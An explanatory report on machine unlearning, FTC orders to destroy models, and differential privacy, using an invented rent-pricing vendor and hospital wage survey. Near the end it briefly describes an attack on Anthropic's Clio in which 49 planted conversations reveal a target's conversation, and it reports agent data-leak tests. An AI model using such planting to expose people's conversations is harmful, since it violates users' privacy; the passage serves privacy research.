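Retraining a small model takes little compute. A vendor that rebuilds its pricing model from scratch every month can leave out a tenant's lease at the next rebuild, if it has kept the other leases. California's privacy law gives businesses 45 days to answer a deletion request, extendable to 90 (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, 2024).

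But exact unlearning may leave the model unchanged. Suppose Ash withdraws its three leases and the vendor retrains its renewal formula on the other five. One tenant got a 3 percent increase and stayed, and three of the four who got 8 percent stayed, so training gives 1.15 and 0.05 again, even though Ash's records no longer contribute. If Birch withdraws instead, the 0.05 falls to zero, because the only tenant who left was Birch's. In a pool of thousands of leases, the relation will usually survive any one landlord's departure because other landlords' records also support it.

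### Sharded retraining

For larger models, Bourtoule and colleagues designed a way to retrain only part of the system. They call it SISA, for its four steps:

1. Sharding: the developer divides the records into groups called shards, with each record in only one.
2. Isolation: the developer trains a separate model on each shard and passes nothing between them.
3. Slicing: the developer divides each shard into slices and trains in stages, on one slice, then on two, and so on. Before adding each slice, it saves a copy of the parameters.
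4. Aggregation: at runtime, every model makes a prediction, and the software combines them by a vote or an average.

To delete a record, the developer finds its shard and slice, loads the copy of the model saved before training on that slice, and repeats the training from that point without the record. The models for the other shards were not trained on it, so they don't need retraining.

Suppose the vendor splits 10,000 leases into 10 shards of 1,000, and each shard into five slices of 200. If each stage makes one pass through its data, the five stages process 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 leases, a total of 3,000 per shard. Training all 10 models means processing 30,000 leases. Bourtoule and colleagues found that training time is proportional to the number of records processed, so these counts can be used to compare training times.

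| Slice with the deleted lease | Leases to process again | Saving compared with retraining everything |
|---|---|---|
| fifth | 1,000 | 30 times faster |
| fourth | 1,800 | 17 times |
| third | 2,400 | 12.5 times |
| second | 2,800 | 11 times |
| first | 3,000 | 10 times |

A lease is equally likely to be in any slice, so the average cost is 2,200 leases, about 14 times less than retraining everything.

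The savings shrink when many requests arrive together. With 30 requests, each shard has about a 96 percent chance of containing at least one of the leases, so the vendor would have to retrain nearly every model. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding saves time only with fewer than three requests per shard.

They tested the method with 20 shards of 50 slices each. It handled eight deletion requests 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a set of shopping records, and 18 requests 2.45 times faster on images of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs in 1,000 categories, it was only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced that loss to about two points.

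Accuracy falls because each model learns from fewer records. Only one of the vendor's 10 models would be trained on Cedar's penthouse. If that model predicts $3,100 and the other nine predict $1,500, the average is $1,660. That average hides Cedar's rent but is too low to be useful as a penthouse price.

When a firm leaves the pool, the vendor has many records to remove. If it has scattered Birch's 1,000 leases at random, they will be in every shard. The vendor could instead put all of a landlord's leases in one shard, much as Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping the records that people are most likely to want deleted. Deletion would then require retraining only that shard's model, but each model would learn from fewer landlords and might reflect those landlords' peculiarities.

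A developer must set up the shards before training. Decision trees can use shards but gain nothing from slices, because adding data requires rebuilding the tree. Researchers are still adapting the method. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026), for example, uses it to remove a whole category from image classifiers.

### Approximate unlearning

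Retraining a large language model can be very expensive, and developers rarely train one in shards. Approximate unlearning alters the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data.

Training lowers a model's error on a record, and the most direct unlearning methods raise it again. It is hard to know when to stop. In the vendor's rent model, moving the top-floor premium from $1,600 up to $5,000 or down below zero would increase the squared error on the penthouse, which has no maximum. Retraining without the penthouse would leave no premium. A variant called gradient difference therefore also keeps lowering the error on data that the developer wants the model to retain.

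Other methods adapt a technique used to train chatbots, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Negative preference optimization (NPO) uses only the worse answers, which it takes from the unwanted data. It makes smaller changes as those answers become less likely than they were in the original model, which reduces the risk of ruining the model. Developers can also train a model to say that it doesn't know.

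Another group of methods changes the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers a neural network computes between input and answer. One of these methods, RMU, pushes the numbers in a random direction whenever the input concerns the unwanted topic, so the rest of the network receives little useful information.

Few of these methods come with a proof of removal. For simple models such as linear regression, "certified removal" can correct the parameters in one step and add noise to mask any remaining influence of the deleted data. Bourtoule and colleagues note that its guarantee is only probabilistic.

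Most approximate methods don't need the full training set, but they do need examples of what the model should forget. The vendor has erased its leases, so it would have to ask Cedar for a copy of the one it wanted the model to forget.

### How researchers test forgetting

The early unlearning tests for language models date from 2024. TOFU trains a model on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then applies an unlearning method to remove information about some of them. Because the authors don't exist, researchers can train a comparison model on data that contains nothing about the removed ones. A statistical test measures how closely the altered model's scores on questions about the removed authors resemble the comparison model's.

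MUSE uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It checks whether the model can still continue passages word for word, whether it retains information from them and whether a membership test can detect that they were in the training data. It also checks the model's remaining abilities and how well the unlearning method handles large or repeated removals. WMDP tests whether a model can still correctly answer multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) points out that the model acquired this knowledge during its general training, not from data the researchers had just added.

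Later benchmarks tried to correct the weaknesses of these tests. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) rephrases TOFU's test questions because they are reused from training, which may inflate the scores. *LUME* (2025) criticizes MUSE for relying entirely on real documents, which makes a clean comparison difficult, and TOFU for covering only biographies.

A method can easily make a model forget data if it is allowed to damage the model's other knowledge, so the benchmarks also measure what the model has kept. On the Harry Potter part of MUSE, *EvoMU* (2026) found that several methods greatly reduced memorization but badly damaged the model's knowledge of related material it was supposed to keep.

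The harshest recent results come from *K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which tested models working as agents that can search files and use other software. An agent can leak a secret in its final answer, its reasoning, its requests to other software or the results that come back. Yu and colleagues invented personal details such as dates of birth, placed them in the model's parameters, its prompt or a searchable store, and checked six such channels for leaks.

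None of 20 published unlearning methods demonstrably removed a secret from the parameters. Some left it easy to extract, and others broke the agent or failed to match a model retrained without the secret. Only a method that scrambles the input met Yu and colleagues' standard for selective forgetting, and it doesn't change the parameters. When the secret was in the prompt or the store, the agent revealed it in 22 to 86 percent of queries, but the TOFU and MUSE benchmarks detected no leak because they test only the parameters.

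Yu and colleagues also found that the best method varied by model, so a good result on one vendor's model is weak evidence that the same method will work on another's. Removing a lease from a model does not help if the software can still look it up in a database.

### Forgotten material that comes back

If an altered model recovers a fact after brief training on other material, the fact must still have been in its parameters, and the unlearning method had only blocked access to it. This is more worrying than a model relearning a fact it is taught again, which any model can do. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) summarizes several studies that restored most supposedly unlearned models through such training, in some cases with harmless text on the same subject. A vendor that trains its model on new leases every month may accidentally restore unlearned facts in the same way.

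Compression can also bring back unlearned material. To run a model more cheaply, companies often round its parameters to fewer digits. With four bits, each parameter can take only 16 values. Suppose those values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves a parameter from 0.32 to 0.34. Both round to 0.3, so the compressed parameter is the same as if unlearning had never happened. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues found in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) that standard methods often make changes too small to survive this rounding. They put the changes into a small add-on instead, which makes them large enough to last. Wang, Deng and colleagues point out in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) that compression weakens forgetting more than it weakens general ability, so a company might not notice the problem.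 Their remedy is to alter only the layers that matter most for forgetting.

*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports how a newer unlearning method performs after the model is compressed to four bits. The model's score for repeating MUSE's news articles word for word rose from 1.1 to 5.8 out of 100, and its score for knowing their contents rose from 19.4 to 28.8. On the Harry Potter books, compression restored none of the removed material.

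Newer benchmarks retest unlearned models after changing them further. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) retested 150 unlearned models on 20 measures after compression and after one more pass of training. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) gives the same further training to an unlearned model and to one never trained on the data, then compares how much each model's score changes.

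Sondej and colleagues suggest that these failures occur because most methods change the parts of a model that handle a subject's general vocabulary, such as "virus" in biology. Ordinary text uses the same parts, so changing them damages other abilities, and further training on the subject quickly reverses the changes. RepSelect changes only the parts specific to the unwanted material.

They tested it on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and allowed every method the same small loss of performance on ordinary text. The table shows the altered models' accuracy on hazardous biology when the prompt included five worked examples.

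| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No unlearning | 51.7% |
| NPO | 51.1% |
| Gradient difference | 39.4% |
| RMU | 29.4% |
| RepSelect | 0.1% |

RepSelect kept general knowledge within 1 to 2 percent of the original model's. Ten more passes of training on related material raised the probability of the forgotten answers only from 1.7 to 3.3 percent. The older methods might have removed more if the test had allowed more damage.

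The method worked less well against abusive replies. After further training, it had cut the probability of each token by only 13 percent. Over a 50-token reply the cuts compound, leaving about 0.1 percent of the original chance that the model writes the whole reply. But a rent figure may be only two tokens long, and the same cut per token would leave 76 percent of the original chance that the model outputs it.

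### Data, inferences and outputs

Bogen and colleagues argue that people use the word "unlearning" for aims that need different tools. One aim is to remove particular records from the training data, which only retraining guarantees. Another is to remove what a model has inferred from patterns across many records. A deletion request can't specify such a pattern, because no single record contains it. A third aim is to stop a model from producing certain outputs, which developers can attempt with filters or further training.

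Achieving one of these aims doesn't achieve the others. A company could retrain a model without a woman's medical records, and the model could still predict her illness from her age and address because it was trained on data from people like her. One image generator trained without unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse could still draw him because its training data included visitors' photographs. Filters have the opposite limitation because they block outputs but leave the information in the model's parameters. A filter that blocks Spiderman may also need information about what he looks like, in which case the system as a whole still contains that information.

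In the vendor's case, retraining without the penthouse removes Cedar's rent from the model. A filter could instead block prices for top floors, but anyone who bought the model could still read the $3,100 from its parameters. Neither step changes the 0.05, which concerns antitrust regulators most. To remove it, the vendor would have to drop every landlord's records or stop using the formula.

Bogen and colleagues accept that some approximate methods, such as suppressing outputs, may satisfy some laws. In 2019 the EU's highest court held that Google could comply with a request to be forgotten by hiding search results from users in Europe, without necessarily deleting the underlying data. If a person's only complaint is that she never agreed to the use of her data, removing the data may be enough even if the model can still be used to infer things about her. Lawyers still dispute whether the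 EU's right to erasure covers trained models as well as data, though researchers often read it that way.

Sondej and colleagues are more optimistic and conclude that robust removal is possible without retraining. Whether approximate removal is enough depends largely on who might try to recover the data. Ash sees only recommended rents, so it can't retrain or compress the vendor's model. If the vendor keeps the model on its own servers, an approximate method that withstands repeated queries might protect Cedar well enough. Such a method would be a poor safeguard for a model that the vendor licenses to others or that a hacker might steal. The vendor would also have to run its own tests, because most of this evidence concerns language models.

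### Orders to destroy models

The most drastic way to remove data is to destroy the model, which also removes everything it inferred. The FTC first ordered this in 2019, in its case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had collected data from Facebook users. According to *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Sokler, Hecht and colleagues, 2024), the FTC reasons that a company should not profit from illegally collected data or from an algorithm developed with it.

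Everalbum used pictures from customers of its photo-storage app, Ever, to develop face recognition. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 90 days to destroy any model developed "in whole or in part" with the biometric data of Ever's users. In the *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2021), Chopra wrote that the FTC must deprive wrongdoers of technology built on unlawfully collected images.

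The order covers a whole model if any of the data was used to build it, so no one has to trace one photo's influence. It is less clear whether the order covers a second model trained only on the first one's predictions. The vendor could pass on its 0.05 through such a model.

The public evidence that Everalbum complied comes from the company itself. The order required Everalbum to submit a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It also let the FTC demand records and interview staff, but unlike the RealPage settlement, it didn't appoint an outside monitor. The World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group, persuaded the FTC to publish the company's compliance report.

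In that report, the company, by then called Paravision, wrote that it had submitted the required statements on time and had not trained its current products on Ever's data. The report doesn't describe the destroyed models. Sokler and colleagues concluded that FTC orders "have led to the destruction of algorithms", but the report shows only that the company said it had destroyed its algorithms.

In other cases there may have been no model to destroy. The Kurbo settlement required WW to destroy any algorithms derived from children's data, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out that the government hadn't accused the company of training any. In 2023 the FTC included similar terms in settlements with the education company Edmodo, Amazon's camera business Ring and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used face recognition to look for shoplifters.

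The FTC has since become more reluctant to order deletion. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos and demographic data to the AI company Clarifai in 2014 to train face-recognition models. The settlement required no deletion. On the same day, Commissioner Mark Meador said that people see deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures", though he did not rule them out (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*).

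Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of wrongdoing, certified to the agency in April that it had deleted three million photos, and it told a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). Clarifai had held the photos for about 12 years, far longer than any of the antitrust age thresholds. It did not respond when Reuters asked how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them.

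## Differential privacy for shared statistics

Exact unlearning tries to produce the model that would have existed if a firm had never supplied its data. Differential privacy instead limits in advance how much any one firm's data can affect a result, which leaves little to undo later. Researchers first developed it for published statistics, and the hospital wage survey illustrates its drawbacks.

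### The definition

In 2006, Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, described a trusted server that holds a confidential database and adds random noise to its answers. Let *D* and *D′* be two databases that differ in one entry, *M* the procedure that produces an answer, and *S* any set of possible answers. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair and every *S*,

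Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) is in *S*]

Under differential privacy, changing one entry can't make any answer more than e^ε times as likely, where e is about 2.718. ε (epsilon), often called the privacy budget, is a policy choice. At ε = 0, the answer wouldn't depend on the data, so it would be perfectly private but useless.

Suppose an outsider thinks the data contains either one hospital's record or another's, with a 50 percent chance of each. The odds are 1 to 1, and no answer can raise them above e^ε to 1. At ε = 1 that is 2.72 to 1, so the outsider can become at most 73 percent sure. At ε = 2 the limit is 88 percent, and at ε = 5 it is above 99 percent. Most answers move the odds by less than the maximum.

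Many systems use a looser version, which Annamalai and colleagues write by adding a small term, δ (delta), to the right-hand side. Dwork and colleagues show why δ has to be tiny with the example of a server that picks one of *n* records at random and publishes it in full. Changing one record affects the output only if the server picks that record, so the server satisfies the looser definition with δ = 1/*n*, even though it always exposes somebody. In a survey of five hospitals, a δ of 0.2 would allow the server to publish one hospital's full record.

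### Why outside knowledge doesn't help

Four hospitals that share their wages with each other can subtract them from a five-hospital total and learn exactly what the fifth pays. The differential privacy inequality must hold for every pair of databases that differ in one entry, so it covers a reader who already knows all the other entries. At ε = 1, the same 73 percent ceiling applies to the four hospitals as to an outsider.

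The limit also holds if a rival later buys a commercial database or gets better software. Further calculations with the published answer can't reveal more about one hospital's entry than the answer originally allowed. An age threshold can't guarantee this because it relies on prices changing, and an aggregation threshold can't because it relies on readers not knowing too much about the other contributors.

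### Noise for five hospitals

The standard way to meet the definition for an average is the Laplace mechanism, named after the bell-like but sharply peaked distribution that supplies the noise. For the wage survey it takes four steps:

1. The survey manager sets a range, say $30 to $60 an hour, and counts any wage outside it as the nearest limit.
2. The manager works out the sensitivity, which is the most that one hospital could change the result. With five hospitals, moving one wage from $30 to $60 moves the average by $30 ÷ 5, or $6.
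3. A computer draws random noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of sensitivity ÷ ε. Larger errors in either direction become exponentially less likely. The standard deviation is √2 times the scale, so at ε = 1 it is about $8.49.
4. The manager publishes the average plus the noise.

Suppose the other four hospitals know that their wages add up to $170, and they suspect that the fifth pays either $30 or $60. The true average is either $40 or $46. If the reported average is $50, the noise must have been $10 in the first case or $4 in the second, and $4 of noise is e^(6/6), or 2.72, times as likely as $10. The four hospitals can be 73 percent sure that the fifth pays $60. If the reported average is $43, the size of the noise is $3 in both cases and they learn nothing.

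This protection makes the survey almost useless. The reported average will differ from the true average by more than $10 about 19 percent of the time, while hospitals in the region typically differ from the average by only $2. A hospital could better judge whether it pays enough by reading job advertisements.

With 500 hospitals, one wage can move the average by only 6 cents, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 8 cents. Each hospital is as well protected as before. To isolate one wage, the other 499 would have to multiply the published average by 500, which also multiplies the noise and leaves a typical error of about $42, the same as with five hospitals.

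Differential privacy therefore requires the most noise at five contributors, the fewest the safety zone allowed. Under the safety zone's 25 percent cap on each contributor's weight, one hospital can move the average by at most $7.50, which calls for noise of about $10.60 at ε = 1. But the safety zone allowed the average to be published without noise. Under the 70 percent cap in the Agri Stats settlement, one contributor could move such an average by $21, and hiding its contribution would take noise of almost $30, about the whole range of wages.

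A narrower range reduces the noise. If the manager allows only $38 to $48, the standard deviation falls to $2.83, but a hospital that pays $55 counts as paying $48. The manager also has to choose the range from public information, because a range based on the survey data would reveal something about the highest and lowest wages.

### Whose data one entry covers

The guarantee applies to whatever counts as one entry, called the privacy unit. Suppose each of the five hospitals reports the wages of 200 nurses, and the manager treats each nurse as an entry. One nurse among 1,000 can move the average by 3 cents, so noise of about 4 cents is enough to protect each nurse well at ε = 1. But a hospital supplies 200 entries, and changing all of them could make an answer up to e^200 times as likely, a limit too large to protect the hospital. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise ε = 1 and still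 leave every hospital's average exposed. For antitrust purposes, the privacy unit would need to be the firm, which here is the hospital.

The mechanism also assumes that the server's owner is trustworthy. Noise in the published average doesn't stop the survey manager from selling the raw figures or losing them to a hacker. Each hospital could instead add noise to its own wage before sending it, which is known as randomized response. Each would need noise of about $42, and the average of five such wages would be off by about $19, compared with $8.49 when one trusted manager adds the noise. With 500 hospitals, the errors would be about $1.90 and 8 cents. The safety zone's third party therefore allows much less noise, if the hospitals can trust it.

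### What repeated releases cost

Surveys are usually published more than once. Dwork and colleagues compared ε to a budget because a series of answers uses it up. Under the basic composition rule, restated in *Private Sums on Decayed Streams* (Bolot, Fawaz and colleagues, 2011), two releases that satisfy differential privacy at ε₁ and ε₂ together satisfy it at ε₁ + ε₂, however a reader combines them.

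Twelve monthly surveys at ε = 1 can therefore add up to a total of ε = 12. At that level, an attacker who starts with 50 percent confidence in a guess about a hospital's data could reach at most 99.9994 percent. Repeated surveys weaken privacy because independent noise averages out. If the fifth hospital pays the same wage all year, its four rivals can average the twelve reports and cut their typical error about its wage from $42 to $12.

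The manager could keep the yearly total at ε = 1 by giving each month a twelfth of the budget, which would make the noise twelve times larger.

| Hospitals in the survey | Noise in one yearly report at ε = 1 | Noise in each of 12 monthly reports sharing ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $8.49 | $102 |
| 50 | $0.85 | $10.18 |
| 500 | $0.08 | $1.02 |
| 5,000 | under $0.01 | $0.10 |

Composition also applies to overlapping tables. The survey of hospitals that each lacked one service published six averages, and every hospital appeared in five of them. At ε = 1 per average, each hospital's total ε would be 5. With separate averages for 20 cities, the total would be only 1, because each hospital appears in one average.

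### Protection that weakens with age

Ordinary differential privacy protects a wage from ten years ago as much as one from last month, while a three-month age threshold removes all protection on the day the data reach that age. Computer scientists have defined an intermediate approach called privacy expiration. It limits the privacy loss for an item of age *d* to ε × *g*(*d*), where *g* never decreases as the item gets older.

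Andersson, Pagh and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Counting with Gradual Privacy Expiration*, credit the idea of privacy expiration to Bolot and colleagues, whose method handled only the case in which protection ends completely after a set time, the formal equivalent of an age threshold. Andersson and colleagues wanted protection that fades, since a person's visit to a location, for example, may be more sensitive a minute later than a week later.

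Their method applies to running totals. Suppose one lease ends each week, and the vendor publishes a weekly count of all the tenants who have renewed so far. Each lease affects every later count. If the vendor adds fresh noise every week at ε = 0.1, the privacy loss for each lease grows by 0.1 a week, by composition.

Andersson and colleagues instead draw one noise value for each block of one week, two weeks, four weeks, eight weeks and so on. They add the noise from every block that contains a given week to that week's count. If a tenant had left instead of renewing, slightly different noise in a few blocks that together cover the weeks since could have produced the same published counts. Because a few long blocks can cover many years, the privacy loss grows slowly, to at most ε × (2 log₂(*d* + 1) + 2).

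| Age of the lease | Loss with fresh weekly noise | Loss with Andersson and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 1.2 | at most 0.9 |
| 1 year | 5.2 | at most 1.3 |
| 10 years | 52 | at most 2.0 |

This slower loss makes the count less accurate. After ten years the typical error is about 45 tenants out of as many as 520, compared with 14 for fresh noise. But a method without expiration would need even more noise to protect new leases equally well. With Andersson and colleagues' method, the loss for a lease that has just ended is at most 0.2. The standard method, which adds noise to the subtotal for each block, could produce errors of around 210 if it held every lease to 0.2 for the whole ten years. In general, for a series of *T* counts, the largest error with Andersson and colleagues' method grows with log *T*, while the best known bound without expiration grows with the square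 of log *T*.

The method can also include a waiting period. If the vendor leaves each lease out of the count for its first 12 weeks, the lease is perfectly protected during that time, but the count can be up to 12 leases behind. After that, the protection fades gradually, whereas under an antitrust age threshold it ends at once.

Some companies already use a cruder form of expiration. They give each user a privacy budget and reset it after a fixed period, however much has been used. Andersson and colleagues warn that if a company reuses old data, the worst-case privacy loss is multiplied by the number of resets. They cite an earlier analysis that found this practice in Apple's first large deployment.

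Privacy expiration assumes that data become less sensitive with time. This is barely true of employers' pay premiums, for which wage records from Washington State suggested a wait of about 48 years. A regulator can choose any function *g*, but the mathematics doesn't determine which one fits a market. The method also assumes that each contributor supplies one item. A hospital that reports monthly supplies twelve a year, and if its wages hardly change, all twelve contain nearly the same sensitive information.

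Bolot and colleagues offer another approach, which keeps old data fully protected. A publisher can release a total for only the most recent weeks or months, and the error depends on the length of that window, not on how long the series has run. This suits a wage survey, whose readers want recent pay, but a short window contains little data to hide any one item in. They point out that for a window of *W* yes-or-no items, always answering *W*/2 is perfectly private and never wrong by more than *W*/2. For a small enough window, no private method does much better.

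### The 2020 census and the ban on noise

The 2020 US census was the largest public test of differential privacy. The Census Bureau adopted it after its own experiment showed that outsiders could rebuild records from the 2010 tables. According to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), the Bureau added no noise to the state totals that determine seats in Congress, but did add it to the detailed figures that states use to draw voting districts.

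Early tests alarmed many users of the data, who feared the figures would be too inaccurate to use. Republican officials in Alabama sued to block the method but eventually dropped the case, and states drew their districts with the noisy figures.

The complaints had a basis, since Ted accepts in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that the figures were less accurate than in 2010, though he defends the Bureau's choice. He says the Bureau chose differential privacy because it kept the data more useful than the other methods that stopped the attack, and that critics were comparing it with a census whose protection had failed. He adds that differential privacy made the errors visible, while users could more easily ignore the distortion from the Bureau's earlier method, swapping households between places.

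The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (June 2026) forbids the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) to use "noise infusion" in any statistical product. The agencies must prefer coarsening, which means rounding, grouping or publishing ranges, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. According to The Census Project's *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026), the Census Bureau's leaders read the ban as covering both swapping and differential privacy.

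The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) attributes the change to the concern about accuracy and calls the order a positive shift. The change does not affect the published 2020 data. The Bureau acknowledges that coarsening and suppression can reduce the detail it publishes, especially about small places and groups. It plans to release a trial product for the 2030 census in mid-2027. The Census Project (2026), whose members rely on census data, complained in a September letter that the order was delaying new estimates from the American Community Survey, the Bureau's large yearly household survey.

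John Abowd, who led the adoption of differential privacy as the Census Bureau's chief scientist, told NPR that coarsening alone would drastically reduce the detail in the 2030 redistricting data. Johnson and Bowen write in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the order moves the review of published data closer to 1980 census standards, which the Bureau had called insufficient.

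The order also affects business data. The Census Bureau had used noise in County Business Patterns, its yearly figures on local employers, and is looking for alternatives. BEA, which surveys companies, was "poised" to adopt noise but switched to aggregation and rounding because of the order. It says this lets it publish more data while still protecting the companies.

Ted argues that exact figures make attacks much easier, because the attacker only has to solve a system of equations. With noise, the attacker has to work with probabilities and can't be sure of the result. He concedes that coarsening and suppression can work when the statistics are few and already coarse. A single yearly wage average, rounded to the nearest dollar, is close to that case, and differential privacy offers no usable alternative with only five hospitals. The ban does the most harm in large collections of tables,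 where every record is grouped with many others but also contributes to many overlapping figures.

### Standards and summaries of chatbot use

The ban applies to two statistical agencies. In March 2025 NIST, another part of the Commerce Department, had published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), which remains useful to anyone buying differential privacy software. NIST considers the technology fairly mature but says a lack of standards makes it hard to adopt. A vendor may promise that nobody could ever identify a person in the data, and a customer needs a way to check what that promise means. For the wage survey, the customer would have to ask what the value of ε is, whether it covers a nurse or a hospital, and how many releases it covers.

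Google has applied differential privacy to text. *Urania* (2025) presents a system that summarizes how people use chatbots, as Anthropic's Clio does, but with a formal privacy guarantee. *SHIP* (2026) describes the steps, starting with a language model that extracts the user's intent and some keywords from each conversation. Software then groups the conversations with a private clustering method, adds noise to the number of conversations in each group and to the keyword counts, and picks the keywords with the highest noisy counts. Each group's summary draws on those general keywords.

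Differential privacy directly addresses the attack on Clio, in which 49 planted conversations made a description appear only if the target's conversation supplied the fiftieth. Under differential privacy, the description must be almost as likely to appear without the target's conversation, so its appearance reveals little about the target, however many conversations the attacker plants. How much it can reveal depends on ε and on whether the guarantee covers one record or everything a person contributes. Annamalai and colleagues state the guarantee for a single record, and a person who discusses the same illness in 20 conversations would need more protection than that.

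*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (November 2026) used Urania to study what people ask Google's image generator, Nano Banana, to do. It reports that in Urania's earlier tests, a simulated attack found minimal leakage and evaluators preferred Urania's summaries to non-private ones. That preference is surprising, since noise usually makes results worse. One possible reason is that frequent keywords make for clearer summaries than details from individual conversations. Both findings come from Google's own evaluations, but the formal guarantee doesn't depend on them.

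### Trends that the noise does not hide

Differential privacy is meant to let people publish facts about a population while hiding the individuals in it. It doesn't promise that nobody will learn anything about a contributor. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a database that shows a link between smoking and heart disease. Anyone who knows that X smokes can now make a better guess about whether X has heart disease. They don't count this as a violation of privacy, because the guess would improve almost as much if X had stayed out of the database.

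In antitrust, a fact about the population can itself cause harm, and the noise added for differential privacy helps renters only when it makes the statistic useless. Suppose 500 landlords each supply 20 leases on which they asked for an 8 percent increase, and 75 percent of the tenants stayed. One landlord can change that share by at most 0.2 percentage points. At ε = 1, with the landlord as the unit of privacy, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.28 points. Every landlord's own results are well hidden, but all 500 now know that about three in four tenants will accept 8 percent. If only five landlords supply the 10,000 leases, the standard deviation rises to about 28 points, and the figure is useless.

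Differential privacy does more against collusion that depends on catching cheats. Suppose five landlords who have agreed to keep rents high see only a private average of rents between $1,000 and $2,000. At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about $283, so nobody could detect a secret $100 cut by one member, which lowers the average by $20. But the Agri Stats processors raised prices by comparing themselves with an average, without needing to identify anyone. In a market with hundreds of sellers, noise of a few cents would do little to prevent this.

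The competition rules described so far don't use differential privacy. The safety zone predates it, and the RealPage and Agri Stats settlements, both reached after NIST published its guidelines, set no ε. An authority adopting it would have to choose the firm as the unit of privacy and set a total privacy budget for all of a vendor's releases. This would rule out most useful surveys of five firms but allow surveys of 500. The authority would still have to decide whether those 500 firms should have the results.

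## Training models with differential privacy

A survey manager can protect a hospital by adding noise to one published average. A trained model is harder to protect because training adjusts its parameters thousands of times, and usually nobody can work out how much one record changed the final result. Adding enough noise to the finished model to cover the worst case would ruin it. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that adds noise to every adjustment instead. Most private training still relies on this method, called differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD).

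### How DP-SGD works

Suppose the vendor trains its renewal formula, *a* − *b* × increase, this way, starting again from *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0. Each step of training has five parts:

1. The program picks a random batch of leases, giving every lease the same small chance of selection.
2. For each lease in the batch, it calculates the change in *a* and *b* that would reduce the error on that lease.
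3. It measures the length of each change (the square root of the sum of the squares) and shrinks any change longer than a set limit, here 1. This is clipping.
4. It adds up the clipped changes, adds random noise to the totals and divides by the number of leases in the batch.
5. It moves *a* and *b* a little way in the resulting direction, then picks a new batch.

Ordinary training has no need for the clipping or the noise. Here are three of the eight invented leases at the first step.

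| Lease | Increase | Stayed? | Change before clipping | Length | Change after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | yes | *a* up 1, *b* down 3 | 3.2 | *a* up 0.32, *b* down 0.95 |
| 4 | 8% | yes | *a* up 1, *b* down 8 | 8.1 | *a* up 0.12, *b* down 0.99 |
| 5 | 8% | no | *a* down 1, *b* up 8 | 8.1 | *a* down 0.12, *b* up 0.99 |

After clipping, adding or removing one lease moves the total by a distance of at most 1, which determines how much noise is needed to hide it. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 4. With all eight leases in the batch, the average change raises *a* by 0.19 and lowers *b* by 0.72, but the noise in each average has a standard deviation of 0.5, which nearly drowns out the data. With 8,000 leases in the same proportions, the average change would be the same, but the standard deviation of the noise would fall to 0.0005.

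Every step uses up some of the privacy budget, so the program also keeps a running total. Much of Abadi and colleagues' contribution was a tighter way to calculate that total. In their example, each batch contains 1 percent of the records, the noise is four times the clipping limit and training takes 10,000 steps. Adding up the losses from each step would give an ε well over 100. The best earlier method gave 9.34, and theirs gave 1.26 for the same training. The total stays low partly because an attacker doesn't know which steps used a given record.

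As with published statistics, the guarantee holds whatever an attacker knows about the other records. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a guide for practitioners, explains that it also covers attackers who have the model's parameters, and any output the model produces. This removes a weakness of aggregation thresholds, because Ash could ask a privately trained model for a million recommended rents without learning more about any lease than ε allows. But training a new model on the same leases every month would add to the total privacy loss each time, as monthly surveys do.

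### Where accuracy is lost

Clipping distorts what a model learns. Lease 5 is the only one in the table whose tenant left, and clipping cuts its effect on *b* from 8 to about 1. In the vendor's rent model, clipping would distort the penthouse's estimate most, because the penthouse needs a much larger correction than the standard apartments.

Noise reduces accuracy more in larger models because training adds it to every parameter, while the clipping limit on each record's total change stays the same. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that accuracy also depends heavily on the clipping limit, the amount of noise, the batch size and other settings, and that DP-SGD can amplify existing biases. Groups with few records are at risk because noise hides small groups more easily than large ones.

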